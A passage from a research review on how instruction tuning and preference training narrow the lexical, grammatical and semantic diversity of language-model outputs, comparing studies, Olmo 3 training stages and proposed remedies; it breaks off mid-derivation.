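The newer models' paragraphs differed from the older models' in a similar way. Adjectives, common nouns and transitive verbs were characteristic of the newer models, and personal pronouns such as "I", "you" and "we", often inside quotations, of the older ones. A model that replaces quoted speech with plain reporting loses several word classes, but it may use just as many different words.

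The results for the older texts alone depend heavily on the unit counted. Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues (2025) had already analysed these texts with the same grammar in *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory*. The first two rows below give their entropies converted into effective numbers, as with Hill numbers. The last row compares samples of 25,000 sentences from the human text and each model's text, and gives the number of dictionary entries that appear in only one of the two.

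| Unit | *New York Times* writers | Six base models |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical constructions, effective number | 28 | 25 to 27 |
| Word classes, effective number | 113 | 110 to 131 |
| Dictionary entries found only on this side | 5,302 to 6,212 | 2,015 to 2,745 |

People used a wider range of constructions and more dictionary entries than any of the models, but five of the six models had a more even spread of word classes. Zamaraeva and colleagues say of the last row that people used roughly twice as many entries as each model. That ratio can only apply to entries found in one text but not the other. If the totals differed by a factor of two, the writers and the smallest LLaMA model would share fewer than 700 entries, which is far too few for 25,000 sentences of English.

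A model can therefore have high lexical diversity in Gude and colleagues' sense without having a large vocabulary, as the older base models do. Gude and colleagues' result could hold even if tuned models use a larger number of different words.

#### Different models and different prompts

The two groups of models also differ in ways other than tuning. The newer models had different pretraining data, and most were larger. The base models continued the headline and opening words, while the tuned models received instructions that cast them as professional journalists and asked for one paragraph of two or three sentences, with no title or bullet points. Such instructions could make any model's grammar less varied.

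Sentence length changed sharply between the groups:

| | Average words and punctuation marks per sentence | Sentences of 15 or fewer | Fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* writers | 22 | 32% to 33% | 12% to 13% |
| Older base models | 18 to 19 | 35% to 39% | 10% to 13% |
| Newer tuned models | 26 to 30 | 1% to 4% | 2% |

The two Mistral models are the closest to a matched pair because they are the same size and come from the same developer. Between them, average sentence length rose from 18 to 26 words, and the share of short sentences fell from 38% to 4%. These differences could be due to the prompt, but not to model size.

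Gude and colleagues also found that the newer models used much less varied punctuation. GPT-4o, for example, wrote few quotations, semicolons or em dashes. Because the grammar gives punctuation marks their own classes, this accounts for part of the fall in lexical diversity. Gude and colleagues suspect that developers trained the newer models to avoid false statements, which would make them less likely to invent quotations, names and dates when given only a headline. If so, some of the lost diversity was fabricated detail that a newspaper would not want.

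Both studies found less grammatical variety in tuned models. Guo and colleagues measured the distance between parse trees, and Gude and colleagues measured the spread of constructions. The result from Guo and colleagues deserves more weight because they compared each tuned model with its own base model. Giving both models in each pair the same prompts and parsing their outputs with the English Resource Grammar would show how much of the fall in word classes comes from tuning.

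### Comparisons with people

Several studies report that current chatbots use a richer vocabulary than people. For *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis gave 240 people and four versions of ChatGPT the same essay question from an English test, about whether broad knowledge is better than specialization. Each version wrote 30 essays. A moving 50-word window contained an average of 43.0 distinct words in ChatGPT's essays and 38.5 in people's, counting all forms of a word as one. ChatGPT's essays were also longer, averaging 466 words compared with 273, but the fixed window controls for most of that difference.

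The newer versions were further from the human average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored 41.3 and 41.5, while GPT-4.5 and o4-mini scored 44.2 and 45.0. Human scores were about the same for native and non-native speakers and across education levels from secondary school to doctorate. Kendro and colleagues note that participants received a flat fee and may have hurried, so their essays may not show how richly they can write.

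*SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) found the same pattern in a much broader test. It compared emails, essays, social media posts and workplace messages written by 18 models with human texts from before ChatGPT. Every model's texts had a higher average MTLD than the human texts in all four categories.

Some of this may be an artifact of short texts. The human social media posts and chat messages averaged about 14 words, and MTLD needed at least 20, so Roongta and colleagues could score only the longer ones. The gap between models and people was widest where the human texts were shortest. Emails are the fairest comparison because the models and people wrote emails of similar length. The human emails, from employees of the energy company Enron, had an average MTLD of 101.5. The model averages ranged from 107.3 for GPT-5.4 Mini, only 6% above the human average, to 149.8 for Grok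 4.5. However, the Enron employees were writing about their own affairs, not answering the prompts given to the models.

Other comparisons are less favourable to the models. In *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which uses MATTR with 100-word windows on English and Czech, several models were close to human texts, notably some from Anthropic. Guo and colleagues found that the direction depended on the task:

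| Task | Lexical diversity of human text | Six tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 59.0 | 52.3 to 56.9 |
| Translations from French | 61.2 | 57.2 to 59.4 |
| News summaries | 59.0 | 61.8 to 65.6 |
| Replies in everyday conversation | 40.3 | 40.7 to 50.5 |

The human conversations came from scripts for learners of English, which kept to simple topics, so exceeding their score is weak evidence of diversity. Human stories were more diverse than every model's in vocabulary, grammar and meaning. Nearly all of the sentence structures in the models' stories fell within the human range, but they covered only 35% to 75% of it.

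#### Why "richer than people" does not mean "no narrower than the base model"

Suppose a base model averages 46 types per 50-word window and its tuned version averages 43. Tuning has reduced the model's vocabulary, but the tuned version still scores above the 38.5 that people averaged in the essay study. If the base model had scored 40, tuning would have increased its vocabulary, and the comparison with people would be the same. Kendro and colleagues had no base versions of the ChatGPT models to test, and *SlopBench* doesn't include base models, so we can't tell from either whether tuning reduced or increased vocabulary.

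The human average also depends on which people are sampled. A model with a more varied vocabulary than hurried survey participants may have a less varied one than novelists.

These scores describe single texts, so even a comparison with the base model would not test how similar the answers are to each other. The lower lexical diversity in Gude and colleagues' study and the result from Roongta and colleagues can both be true, although Roongta and colleagues present them as opposites. Gude and colleagues compared the words in single texts with people's, whereas Roongta and colleagues compared the word classes in a whole collection with those of older models.

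Kendro and colleagues did find that richness scores varied less within each version of ChatGPT, with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 0.8 types, than among the human essays, where it was 1.9. *Lexical diversity in human- and LLM-generated text*, an abstract with preliminary results from ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, also describes less variation among the models' texts. However, the human essays came from 240 different writers, and one person who answered the same question 30 times would probably vary less too. Essays with similar richness scores can also say different things.

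Zamaraeva and colleagues found something comparable in grammar. The 12 *New York Times* writers in their study differed more from each other than from the six models, and the models barely differed from each other. Part of this is to be expected, because each model wrote about every subject in the newspaper while a reporter usually covers a few. An average over many subjects is likely to be closer to each reporter than two reporters are to each other. All six models were base models, so tuning did not cause their similarity.

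### Repetition that richness scores miss

#### Openings

Mistral Large had a middling MTLD in *SlopBench* but by far the most repetitive openings. Roongta and colleagues sampled each model up to ten times per task and found the share $p$ of answers that began with the most common five words. With $N$ samples, $p$ cannot be lower than $1/N$, so they rescaled it to run from 0 to 100:

$$T = 100 \times \frac{p - 1/N}{1 - 1/N}.$$

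Mistral Large scored 91.2, so about nine of its ten answers to a typical task began identically. The median model scored 48.7, or about five in ten, and the lowest, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 24.8, or about three in ten. Greetings explain little of this repetition, since removing greetings and headings lowered Mistral Large's score only to 90.0. Some prompts do elicit a particular opening, though. For one follow-up email task, 78% of the answers from all 18 models began with the same five words.

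Model-written stories also have stock openings. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) counts the first four words of sentences. The most common story opening accounted for between 2.7% and 4.4% of openings in the median model and 22% in the most repetitive one. Models from different developers also use the same phrases to introduce a turn in the middle of a story. The most common such phrase in Spanish appeared in the output of all 20 models. Telling a model to avoid clichés did little to reduce this concentration and sometimes increased it, in one case from 32.5% to 53.8%.

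Neither study includes base models, so how much of this repetition comes from tuning is unknown.

#### Grammatical templates

*Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* tests for repeated grammar in summaries by nine tuned models. For film reviews, between 89% and 99.6% of each model's summaries contained at least one of that model's common sequences of six part-of-speech labels, compared with 46% of human-written summaries. Shaib and colleagues tested the effect of temperature and top-p only on OLMo, where changing either made hardly any difference.

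Longer texts have more chances to include a template, so Shaib and colleagues also divided the average number of templates by the average number of words. This makes the difference much smaller in some cases:

| Summaries of | Human summaries with a template | Models' summaries with a template | Human templates per 1,000 words | Models' templates per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 46% | 89% to 99.6% | 40 | 41 to 151 |
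| News articles | 36% | 83% to 97% | 13 | 24 to 42 |
| Medical evidence | 83% | 67% to 99.7% | 49 | 11 to 52 |

For film reviews, OLMo and GPT-4o used about as many templates as people did, after adjusting for length. For medical evidence, where human writers follow a standard form, seven of the nine models used fewer templates per word than people did. News was the only type of text for which every model used clearly more.

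Tuning did not create most of these templates. Shaib and colleagues searched 10 billion tokens of OLMo's pretraining data and found 75% of the model's templates among the 50,000 most common sequences, compared with 34% of randomly chosen sequences. The model already predicted template phrases better than other phrases at its first saved checkpoint, after 4 billion tokens. Tuning could still make a model use familiar templates more often, which would fit the lower syntactic diversity that Guo and colleagues found. Checking this would require counting templates in the base model's summaries too.

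#### Overused words

There is more direct evidence that tuning changes how often models use particular words. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of a Llama model. Nearly all the words that earlier researchers had identified as overused by language models appeared more often in the tuned version's output. In an experiment, people preferred texts that contained more of these words.

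"Delve" is the best-known example. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) reports that "delves" rose from 0.21 occurrences per million words of scientific abstracts in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024, and "underscores" from 4.5 to 45.2. Scientists wrote these abstracts with or without a chatbot, so the figures are only indirect evidence about the models.

Such changes barely affect richness measures. Even in 2024, "delves" occurred only about once in 70,000 words. If a hundred answers each use "delve into" instead of "explore", "examine" or "study", no single answer becomes more repetitive, and the first "delve" in each answer even counts as a new type. Pooling the answers would show the loss of a few types at most, so finding overused words requires comparing each word's frequency separately.

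Lists of overused words also go out of date. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), an analysis of 44 years of papers from a human-computer interaction conference, found that "delve" and similar words peaked in 2024 and had declined by 2026. The papers' vocabulary had also widened, and that change did not reverse. The study favours the explanation that newer models stopped producing words that had become known as signs of AI writing. *SlopBench* fits this explanation, because the median model used "delve" no more often than people did in any of the four categories.

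The models' texts still had far more em dashes, with 1.5 to 16.5 per 1,000 words depending on the model, compared with at most 0.04 in the human collections. But those collections consist of old emails, blogs, tweets and chat messages, whose writers rarely typed the character. GPT-4o's news paragraphs had few em dashes, so the rate depends on the task as well as the model.

### The results side by side

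Of the studies in the table, only the first two compare tuned models with their own base models.

| Study | Comparison | Unit counted | Control for length | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Six tuned models and their bases, stories | Sequences of one to three words; parse trees | 40,000 sampled word sequences | More varied words, less varied grammar after tuning |
| Proskurina and colleagues | Three tuned models and their bases, explanations | Two-word sequences; overlap between explanations | Matched lengths on one of three question sets | Words mixed; explanations more alike after tuning |
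| Gude and colleagues | Newer tuned models and older base models, news | Word classes; constructions | None, but entropy depends less on length than raw counts do | Both less varied in the newer models |
| Zamaraeva and colleagues | Six base models and journalists, news | Word classes; constructions; dictionary entries | 25,000 sentences each for dictionary entries | People ahead on constructions and entries, most models ahead on word classes |
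| Kendro and colleagues | Four ChatGPT versions and 240 people, essays | Words, with all forms counted as one | 50-word window | Models richer |
| Roongta and colleagues | 18 models and older human texts, four kinds of writing | Words | MTLD, doubtful for short messages | Models richer in all 72 comparisons |
| Shaib and colleagues | Nine tuned models and people, summaries | Sequences of six part-of-speech labels | Templates per word | More templates in models for news, slightly to much more for films, mostly fewer for medicine |

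## At which training stage answers become alike

Early studies mostly traced the loss of variety in answers to preference optimization. Later measurements on Olmo 3 showed that instruction tuning can remove most of the variety before preference optimization begins. How much each stage removes seems to depend on the training examples and on how varied the model's answers still are when the stage starts.

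### Early comparisons

Kirk and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts. For instruction tuning, they used about 120,000 posts with human-written summaries. For RLHF, they trained the reward model on about 64,000 human choices between two summaries. As a control, they used best-of-16 sampling, in which the instruction-tuned model writes 16 summaries and the reward model picks one. This applies the same reward without changing the language model's weights.

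RLHF greatly reduced per-prompt diversity, in both wording and meaning. Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with five sizes of OPT, an older family of models, and published the exact scores. The table gives the average embedding distance for three of the sizes:

| OPT model | Per prompt, SFT | Per prompt, RLHF | Across prompts, SFT | Across prompts, RLHF | Across prompts, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
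| 125 million parameters | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

The largest model nearly always wrote the same summary of a given post. Its expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD) score, which is based on the number of distinct word sequences across all 16 summaries, fell from 0.79 to 0.07. Sixteen exact copies of a summary with no internal repetition would score about 1/16, or 0.06.

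The effect across prompts was much weaker. For LLaMA, RLHF lowered across-prompt diversity slightly and best-of-16 did not. Kirk and colleagues concluded that the reward model alone could not explain the drop, and that RLHF makes a model favour one style whatever the prompt. The OPT results support this only in part. RLHF reduced embedding distance across prompts by 0.10 for the smallest model but did not reduce it for the largest, where best-of-N scored slightly lower than RLHF.

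Kirk and colleagues also found that raising the strength of the KL penalty from 0.01 to 1.0 lowered both per-prompt diversity and quality. A stronger penalty should preserve variety, because with a large enough penalty the optimum is the instruction-tuned model itself. The drop may therefore be due more to how the training ran than to the penalty.

The study's first tests on general instructions found no meaningful difference in diversity between the SFT and RLHF models. The researchers suspected that their measures did not suit long answers. Another possible reason is that the SFT model in this test had learned from the answers of a single OpenAI model, so it may already have had little diversity left to lose. The study cannot settle this because it compares RLHF models only with SFT models, not with the base model.

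*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measured each step of a controlled training pipeline and compared the results with publicly available models. According to Karouzos and colleagues, it traced the collapse in creative tasks to the reward step. Work on reasoning points to instruction tuning instead. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* compared pass@1, the chance that a single answer is correct, with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is. During instruction tuning, pass@1 rose while pass@k fell rapidly, and reinforcement learning did not restore pass@k.

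### Thirteen versions of Olmo 3

These studies used different models, tasks and measures, so their disagreement about the stage is hard to interpret. Karouzos and colleagues applied the same tests to 13 versions of Olmo 3, all with 7 billion parameters. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks, including summaries, maths, programming, stories and contested questions. Most tasks had 500 prompts.

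The versions belong to three lines of training:

- Olmo 3 Think learned from about 2.3 million worked answers by two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and then went through DPO and RLVR.
- Olmo 3 Instruct went through the same three stages. Its 2.2 million instruction-tuning examples came from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models, and left out the written reasoning.
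- The six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The table gives the change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the 15 tasks:

| Line | Instruction tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

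The −38 for Instruct is relative to the base model, but its instruction tuning started from the Think checkpoint that had already lost 62% of the base model's diversity. This second round of instruction tuning therefore raised diversity from 38% of the base level to 62%. DPO then removed about as much as that round had added.

Instruction tuning can evidently increase or decrease diversity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from other experiments. It defines mode collapse as answers that are more alike than those in a target set, and finds that some models initially give more varied answers than the target set and others less varied ones. Further fine-tuning brought both kinds of model closer to the target.

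Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between Think and Instruct to their training data. Two related teachers cover a small part of the possible answers, and a model that imitates them closely produces a similarly narrow range, which leaves little variety for DPO to remove. A model trained on more varied sources has more variety before DPO and loses more of it during that stage.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of the number of sources. The Instruct and Think examples also differed in format and content, and the two lines started from different checkpoints. A direct test would tune copies of one base model on answers to the same prompts, using one teacher for the first copy, two for the second and ten for the third.

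Sharing a teacher model might also lead models from different developers to give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues found strong similarity both within and between models, as in the metaphors about time. But they did not test whether tuning caused this similarity, and models trained on much the same web text could give similar answers without sharing a teacher.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks, and no single stage was responsible for the loss on all of them. On stories, Instruct's diversity fell by 49% at instruction tuning and 9% at DPO. On trick questions that invite a common misconception, it fell by 8% at instruction tuning and 48% at DPO. On grade-school maths, DPO raised diversity by 21 points and reinforcement learning then cut it by 37.

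Guo and colleagues found that instruction tuning hardly changed the diversity of an earlier OLMo model's output. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the breadth of the training data explains the disagreement. It may also arise because Guo and colleagues compared stories written for different prompts. In the OPT experiments, diversity scores across prompts barely changed even when answers to the same prompt became much less varied.

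#### What reinforcement learning leaves intact

The 93% for RL-Zero is not strong evidence that reinforcement learning alone is harmless to diversity, because most of the RL-Zero models behaved much like the base model. A judge model chose their stories over the base model's only about half the time. They solved 50% to 61% of grade-school maths problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Olmo 3 Think.

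One RL-Zero model did change a lot after longer training on programming. It solved about two-thirds of 164 problems, while the base model solved at most 18%. The average distance between its programs was 0.44, slightly above the base model's 0.41. But the distance between its correct programs was only 0.07, compared with 0.12 for the base model, and most of the remaining variety was among programs that failed.

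The kind of reward may also matter. The model rewarded for following instructions about format kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average, and the one rewarded for working code kept 88%. Karouzos and colleagues infer that more specific rewards reduce a model's diversity more, though they had only one or two models for each type of reward.

### Why variety of wording rose in one study and fell in another

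RLHF nearly eliminated variety of wording in the OPT models, but in Olmo 3 Think it usually rose. The table compares EAD and embedding distance on five of the 15 tasks:

| Task | EAD, base | EAD, Think | Distance, base | Distance, Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Contested questions | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Reddit summaries | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
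| One-sentence news summaries | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Grade-school maths | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

From the base model to Think, EAD rose on ten tasks and fell on five, while embedding distance fell on all 15.

The studies disagree partly because they started from different models. Kirk and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned model whose EAD was already close to the maximum. Karouzos and colleagues started from a base model that probably repeated itself within its stories. Most of the rise in that model's EAD on stories came at the first training stage, which raised it from 0.23 to 0.73. DPO raised it to 0.83, and reinforcement learning lowered it to 0.80.

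The starting point is only part of the explanation. Both studies used Reddit summaries, so we can compare their results after instruction tuning. EAD fell from 0.79 to 0.07 in the largest OPT model but only from 0.69 to 0.68 in Olmo 3 Instruct. Unlike Olmo, the OPT model had learned to repeat one summary almost word for word.

Several differences could account for this. Kirk and colleagues trained against a learned reward model, while Olmo went through DPO and then RLVR. The Olmo models' summaries were also long, averaging 283 words across the 13 models, which leaves more room to vary the wording. Temperature is an unlikely cause, because Karouzos and colleagues sampled at 0.6 and Kirk and colleagues at 1, and the lower temperature should have made Olmo's wording less varied.

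EAD pools all the answers to a prompt, so repetition within an answer and phrases shared between answers both lower it. Tuning can reduce the repetition and increase the shared phrases, so the score can rise or fall.

The high EAD for Olmo's stories rules out verbatim copying as the main reason for their similarity, because the EAD of 16 near copies could not be much above 0.06. Olmo 3 Think wrote stories with similar content in different words, a change that appeared in embedding distance but not in EAD.

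### Answers without the reasoning

Olmo 3 Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, and that step might make its answers to the same prompt more alike. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning section at the start of each response, so that the model went straight to its answer. If the reasoning caused the loss of diversity, the answers should have become more varied.

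They report that it did not come back on any task. Their scores support this for stories and contested questions but not for summaries:

| Task | Distance, base | Distance, Think | Distance, Think without reasoning | Judge's preference, Think | Judge's preference, without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.540 | 0.199 | 0.245 | 97% | 93% |
| Contested questions | 0.408 | 0.091 | 0.102 | 94% | 89% |
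| Reddit summaries | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38% | 13% |
| News summaries | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 | 98% | 50% |
| One-sentence news summaries | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 | 96% | 74% |

The last two columns show how often a judge model preferred the answer over the base model's for the first two tasks, and over a reference summary for the other three.

For Reddit summaries, removing the reasoning restored 84% of the lost distance in meaning. But the judge rated these summaries far lower, and their wording became more repetitive (EAD fell from 0.78 to 0.56). The base model's summaries also combined more repetitive wording with more distant meanings. The extra distance may therefore come from bad summaries rather than a wider range of good ones.

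Stories and contested questions are better evidence, because removing the reasoning hardly changed their quality. It restored only 13% of the lost distance for stories and 3% for contested questions, so most of the narrowing on these tasks must have another cause. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that this cause lies in the trained weights. However, removing only the reasoning does not rule out that the chat template also contributes, since it reduced diversity in the experiments by Yun and colleagues.

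The model had also never been trained to answer this way. Its accuracy fell from 93% to 75% on grade-school maths and from 77% to 49% on algebra. A model trained from the start to answer directly might behave differently.

### Fewer mistakes or fewer good answers

To find out how much of the lost variety consisted of mistakes, Karouzos and colleagues measured embedding distance twice on tasks with checkable answers, first over all 16 answers and then over only the correct ones. If tuning removed only mistakes, the distance between correct answers would stay the same.

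The last column below divides the fall in distance among correct answers by the fall among all answers:

| Task | All answers, base | All answers, Think | Correct answers, base | Correct answers, Think | Share of the fall that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable constraints | 0.349 | 0.196 | 0.333 | 0.187 | 95% |
| Grade-school maths | 0.172 | 0.051 | 0.135 | 0.050 | 70% |
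| Algebra | 0.146 | 0.062 | 0.119 | 0.059 | 71% |
| Short Python programs | 0.291 | 0.089 | 0.196 | 0.064 | 65% |

Karouzos and colleagues' own estimates are lower, at 83% for instructions, 57% to 64% for maths and 38% for the Python programs, but the tasks rank in the same order. They put the share below 10% on a second set of programming problems, so nearly all the variety lost there consisted of failed programs.

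The comparison among correct answers needs at least two correct answers to a prompt, and the base model produces that many mainly on easier problems. The two models' averages therefore cover somewhat different prompts.

The variety remaining in a model's answers affects how much the model gains from repeated attempts. With one attempt per problem, Olmo 3 Think solved 88% of the second programming set and Instruct solved 81%. With 16 attempts, Think solved 96% and Instruct solved 98%.

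*Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* reported a general fall in pass@k, but this did not appear in Olmo 3 Think. Its chance of solving an algebra problem at least once in 16 attempts was 79%, compared with 76% for the base model. For geometry, it was 60%, compared with 50%. Sixteen attempts may be too few for the base model's variety to give it an advantage. Olmo 3 Think had also learned from millions of worked solutions, which could have taught it to solve new problems while narrowing its methods.

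Six of the 15 tasks, including algebra and the second programming set, overlapped noticeably with the training data, but Karouzos and colleagues found similar patterns on the tasks with little overlap. Every result comes from one family of models at one size, which is a more serious limit. The two supervised lines ended with similar diversity, at 38% and 34% of the base level, and Karouzos and colleagues suggest that data affects when diversity falls but not how far. Two lines that share an early checkpoint are weak evidence that diversity falls to the same level whatever the data.

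### Larger models and a possible remedy

Springer and colleagues found that larger models keep less variety after tuning, even though they have learned more stories. They compared base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and Llama 3, from 1 to 70 billion. Each model wrote stories that began "Once upon a time", and the researchers scored the stories with their entropy measure for labelled attributes.

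Larger base models wrote more varied stories, while larger tuned models wrote less varied ones. Asking a tuned model to brainstorm first, or to write several stories at once, made its stories more varied, but still less varied than the base models' stories. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of instruction tuning, since at least the Llama models had also gone through preference optimization.

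Springer and colleagues therefore ran their own instruction tuning with different settings and amounts of data. The better a model predicted held-out tuning examples, the less varied its stories were. Adding more examples reduced variety further. This fits the account of the Olmo results in which a model reproduces the range of its training answers. Larger models imitate those answers more closely, and more examples with the same narrow range reinforce that range.

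Their remedy separates what an answer is about from how the model writes it. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y$ the response and $z$ a short description of the response's content. The tuned model should follow

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z R(z \mid x)\,Q^{\star}(y \mid x, z),$$

where $R$ is the wide spread of content learned in pretraining and $Q^{\star}$ is the way of responding learned in tuning. Ordinary instruction tuning replaces both.

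To keep $R$, Springer and colleagues put a description before each pretraining document, such as "TOPIC: family relationships" and "ACTION: departure". The model learns to write a description and then a matching text. The instruction-tuning examples also have descriptions, but the training loss excludes errors in predicting them, so tuning does not directly push the model to copy their narrow range. When a user asks for a story, the model samples a description and then writes a story to fit it.

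On the story test, a 2.5-billion-parameter model trained this way kept about 85% of the diversity that ordinary instruction tuning removes from the base model. In the best case, the loss of diversity was one-sixth of that from ordinary tuning. Because the method changes pretraining, a developer cannot simply apply it to a finished model.

The story test also scores attributes close to those in the descriptions, so it could miss other kinds of sameness. These are worth checking for because *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that models still wrote stories with similar emotional arcs and types of opening, even after training designed to preserve diversity. Measures of vocabulary and embedding distance can miss both.

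### Whether the other answers are still available

A narrow default matters less if users can easily override it. For instance, a model might suggest a meat dish to most people but give a good vegan recipe on request. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tests whether training towards one point of view also makes the opposite view harder to get.

They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable actions that reflect opposing cultural values. There were six pairs of values, including individualism and collectivism. For each pair, they trained one copy of a model towards each value, which gave 12 runs per model. They applied instruction tuning to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, and also tried DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

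All three methods made the models choose the trained side most of the time. With instruction tuning, the models chose it on nearly all new questions after only a small part of the first pass through the data. The effect extended to topics absent from the training questions and to answers in the models' own words.

Dierking and colleagues then described one side's principle in the prompt and told the model to follow it. The models could do this for both sides at first, but as training continued they increasingly chose the trained side regardless of the instruction. Weaker regularization towards the original model made this worse. The ability to argue for the opposing side in free-form answers lasted longer. Some models could still do this after they no longer picked that side's option, until further training weakened this ability too.

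In most failures, the models could no longer identify which option matched the requested view. Less often, a model identified the right option but did not choose it. Training the models only to match options with views restored much of their ability to follow instructions and left their default answers mostly unchanged. A developer may therefore be able to repair this ability without changing the default.

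The training in this experiment was deliberately one-sided, whereas commercial models learn from many objectives at once. The experiment shows what strong training pressure can do, but it does not measure how far any commercial model has lost this ability. More encouragingly, in experiments by Zhang and colleagues, changing the prompt alone restored more than half of the variety that a tuned model's poems had lost.

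### When one answer contains several

Suppose a base model answers "Should I rent or buy a home?" four times, once about interest rates, once about moving for work, once about repairs and once about savings. The tuned model covers all four points every time. Its answers are nearly identical, and the embedding distance between them is close to zero. But together they contain the same points as the base model's answers, and a user who reads only one gets all four.

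Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that much of the measured loss of diversity comes from removing poor answers and from gathering into each answer content that was previously spread across several. In ecologists' terms, this gathering raises diversity within each answer and lowers diversity between answers, but leaves total diversity unchanged.

The argument is most convincing for advice and contested questions, where one response can present several views. The Olmo models' answers to contested questions averaged 723 words, which is easily long enough to do this. The fall in embedding distance from 0.41 to 0.09 on those questions could mean that views disappeared, or that each answer included more of them. The argument is weaker for jokes and stories, because a fuller version of the same plot doesn't help a user who wants a different one.

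Counting distinct claims, as Wright and colleagues do, would help decide between these explanations. If the tuned model's 16 answers together make as many different claims as the base model's, tuning has put content that was spread across the answers into each one. If they make fewer, some content has been lost. The conclusions would still need a separate check, because a model can list every consideration and still recommend buying in all 16 answers.

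## Why tuning concentrates probability on a few answers

Researchers first used "mode collapse" for image generators that had learned to produce only a few kinds of picture. The term spread to chatbots through *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture about text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model tuned to follow instructions. When asked for a random number between 0 and 100, this model strongly favoured 97, while davinci, an older untuned model, spread its probability much more evenly. The tuned model also gave nearly the same evasive reply to many odd questions, such as whether bugs are real.

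The post's original title attributed mode collapse to RLHF. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* later corrected this, because OpenAI had probably not used RLHF on this model. OpenAI had instead used supervised training on examples written by people and on model outputs that raters had given the highest score.

Another Conjecture post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, compared text-davinci-002 with its actual base model, code-davinci-002, and with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The RLHF model did not show the preference for 97, and the base model's answers to four prompts for random numbers were not consistently more varied than those of the tuned models. The post argues that RLHF's KL penalty, which ordinary supervised training generally lacks, should limit the loss of entropy. Four prompts are little evidence, though, and the post adds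 that OpenAI's later report on GPT-4 showed lower entropy after RLHF.

One commenter objected that the entropy of single tokens is the wrong measure, because a model could have many likely words at every step of a story and still end every story with a wedding.

The two posts cannot show which method concentrates probability on a few answers, partly because text-davinci-002 was trained with both methods. A model that imitates only top-rated outputs learns what raters prefer, even if the training is supervised.

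Newer models fail the same kind of test. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) prompted models to choose uniformly among several options, and more than 94% of calls returned the same one. On some prompts, the gap between logits exceeded 14, or odds of over a million to one. A temperature of 2 would only reduce those odds to about 1,100 to one.

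### Imitating a narrow set of examples

Supervised training raises the probability of the demonstrated token at the expense of all the others. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows how much each token loses. One training step lowers the logit of each token $j$ that was not demonstrated in proportion to $f_j$, the model's probability for that token. The logit of the demonstrated token $i$ rises by the sum of these decreases, which is proportional to $1 - f_i$.

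Suppose the example is "I like coffee" and the model's probabilities before training are as follows:

| Next word | Probability | Change in logit, before scaling by the learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| music | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| coffee | 0.2 | +0.8 |
| rain | 0.1 | −0.1 |

"Tea" loses the most probability because the model gave it the highest probability to begin with, even though it is a good continuation. If this is the only training example, training continues until "coffee" has all the probability.

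Probability stops concentrating earlier when the examples are more varied. If 60% of the examples say "coffee" and 40% say "tea", the upward and downward pushes cancel when the model gives the two words 60% and 40%. The standard loss therefore makes the model match the spread of its examples rather than favour a single answer, but a tuning set often contains only one answer to each prompt. The range may be narrower still if the answers also come from a few similar sources, as they did for Olmo 3 Think.

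Some clichés come from the tuning data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one open model's tendency to write about lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

### The best possible model under a reward

RLHF gives each answer $y$ a reward $r(y)$ and subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the instruction-tuned one. With $p_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model's probabilities, training tries to find the $p$ that maximizes

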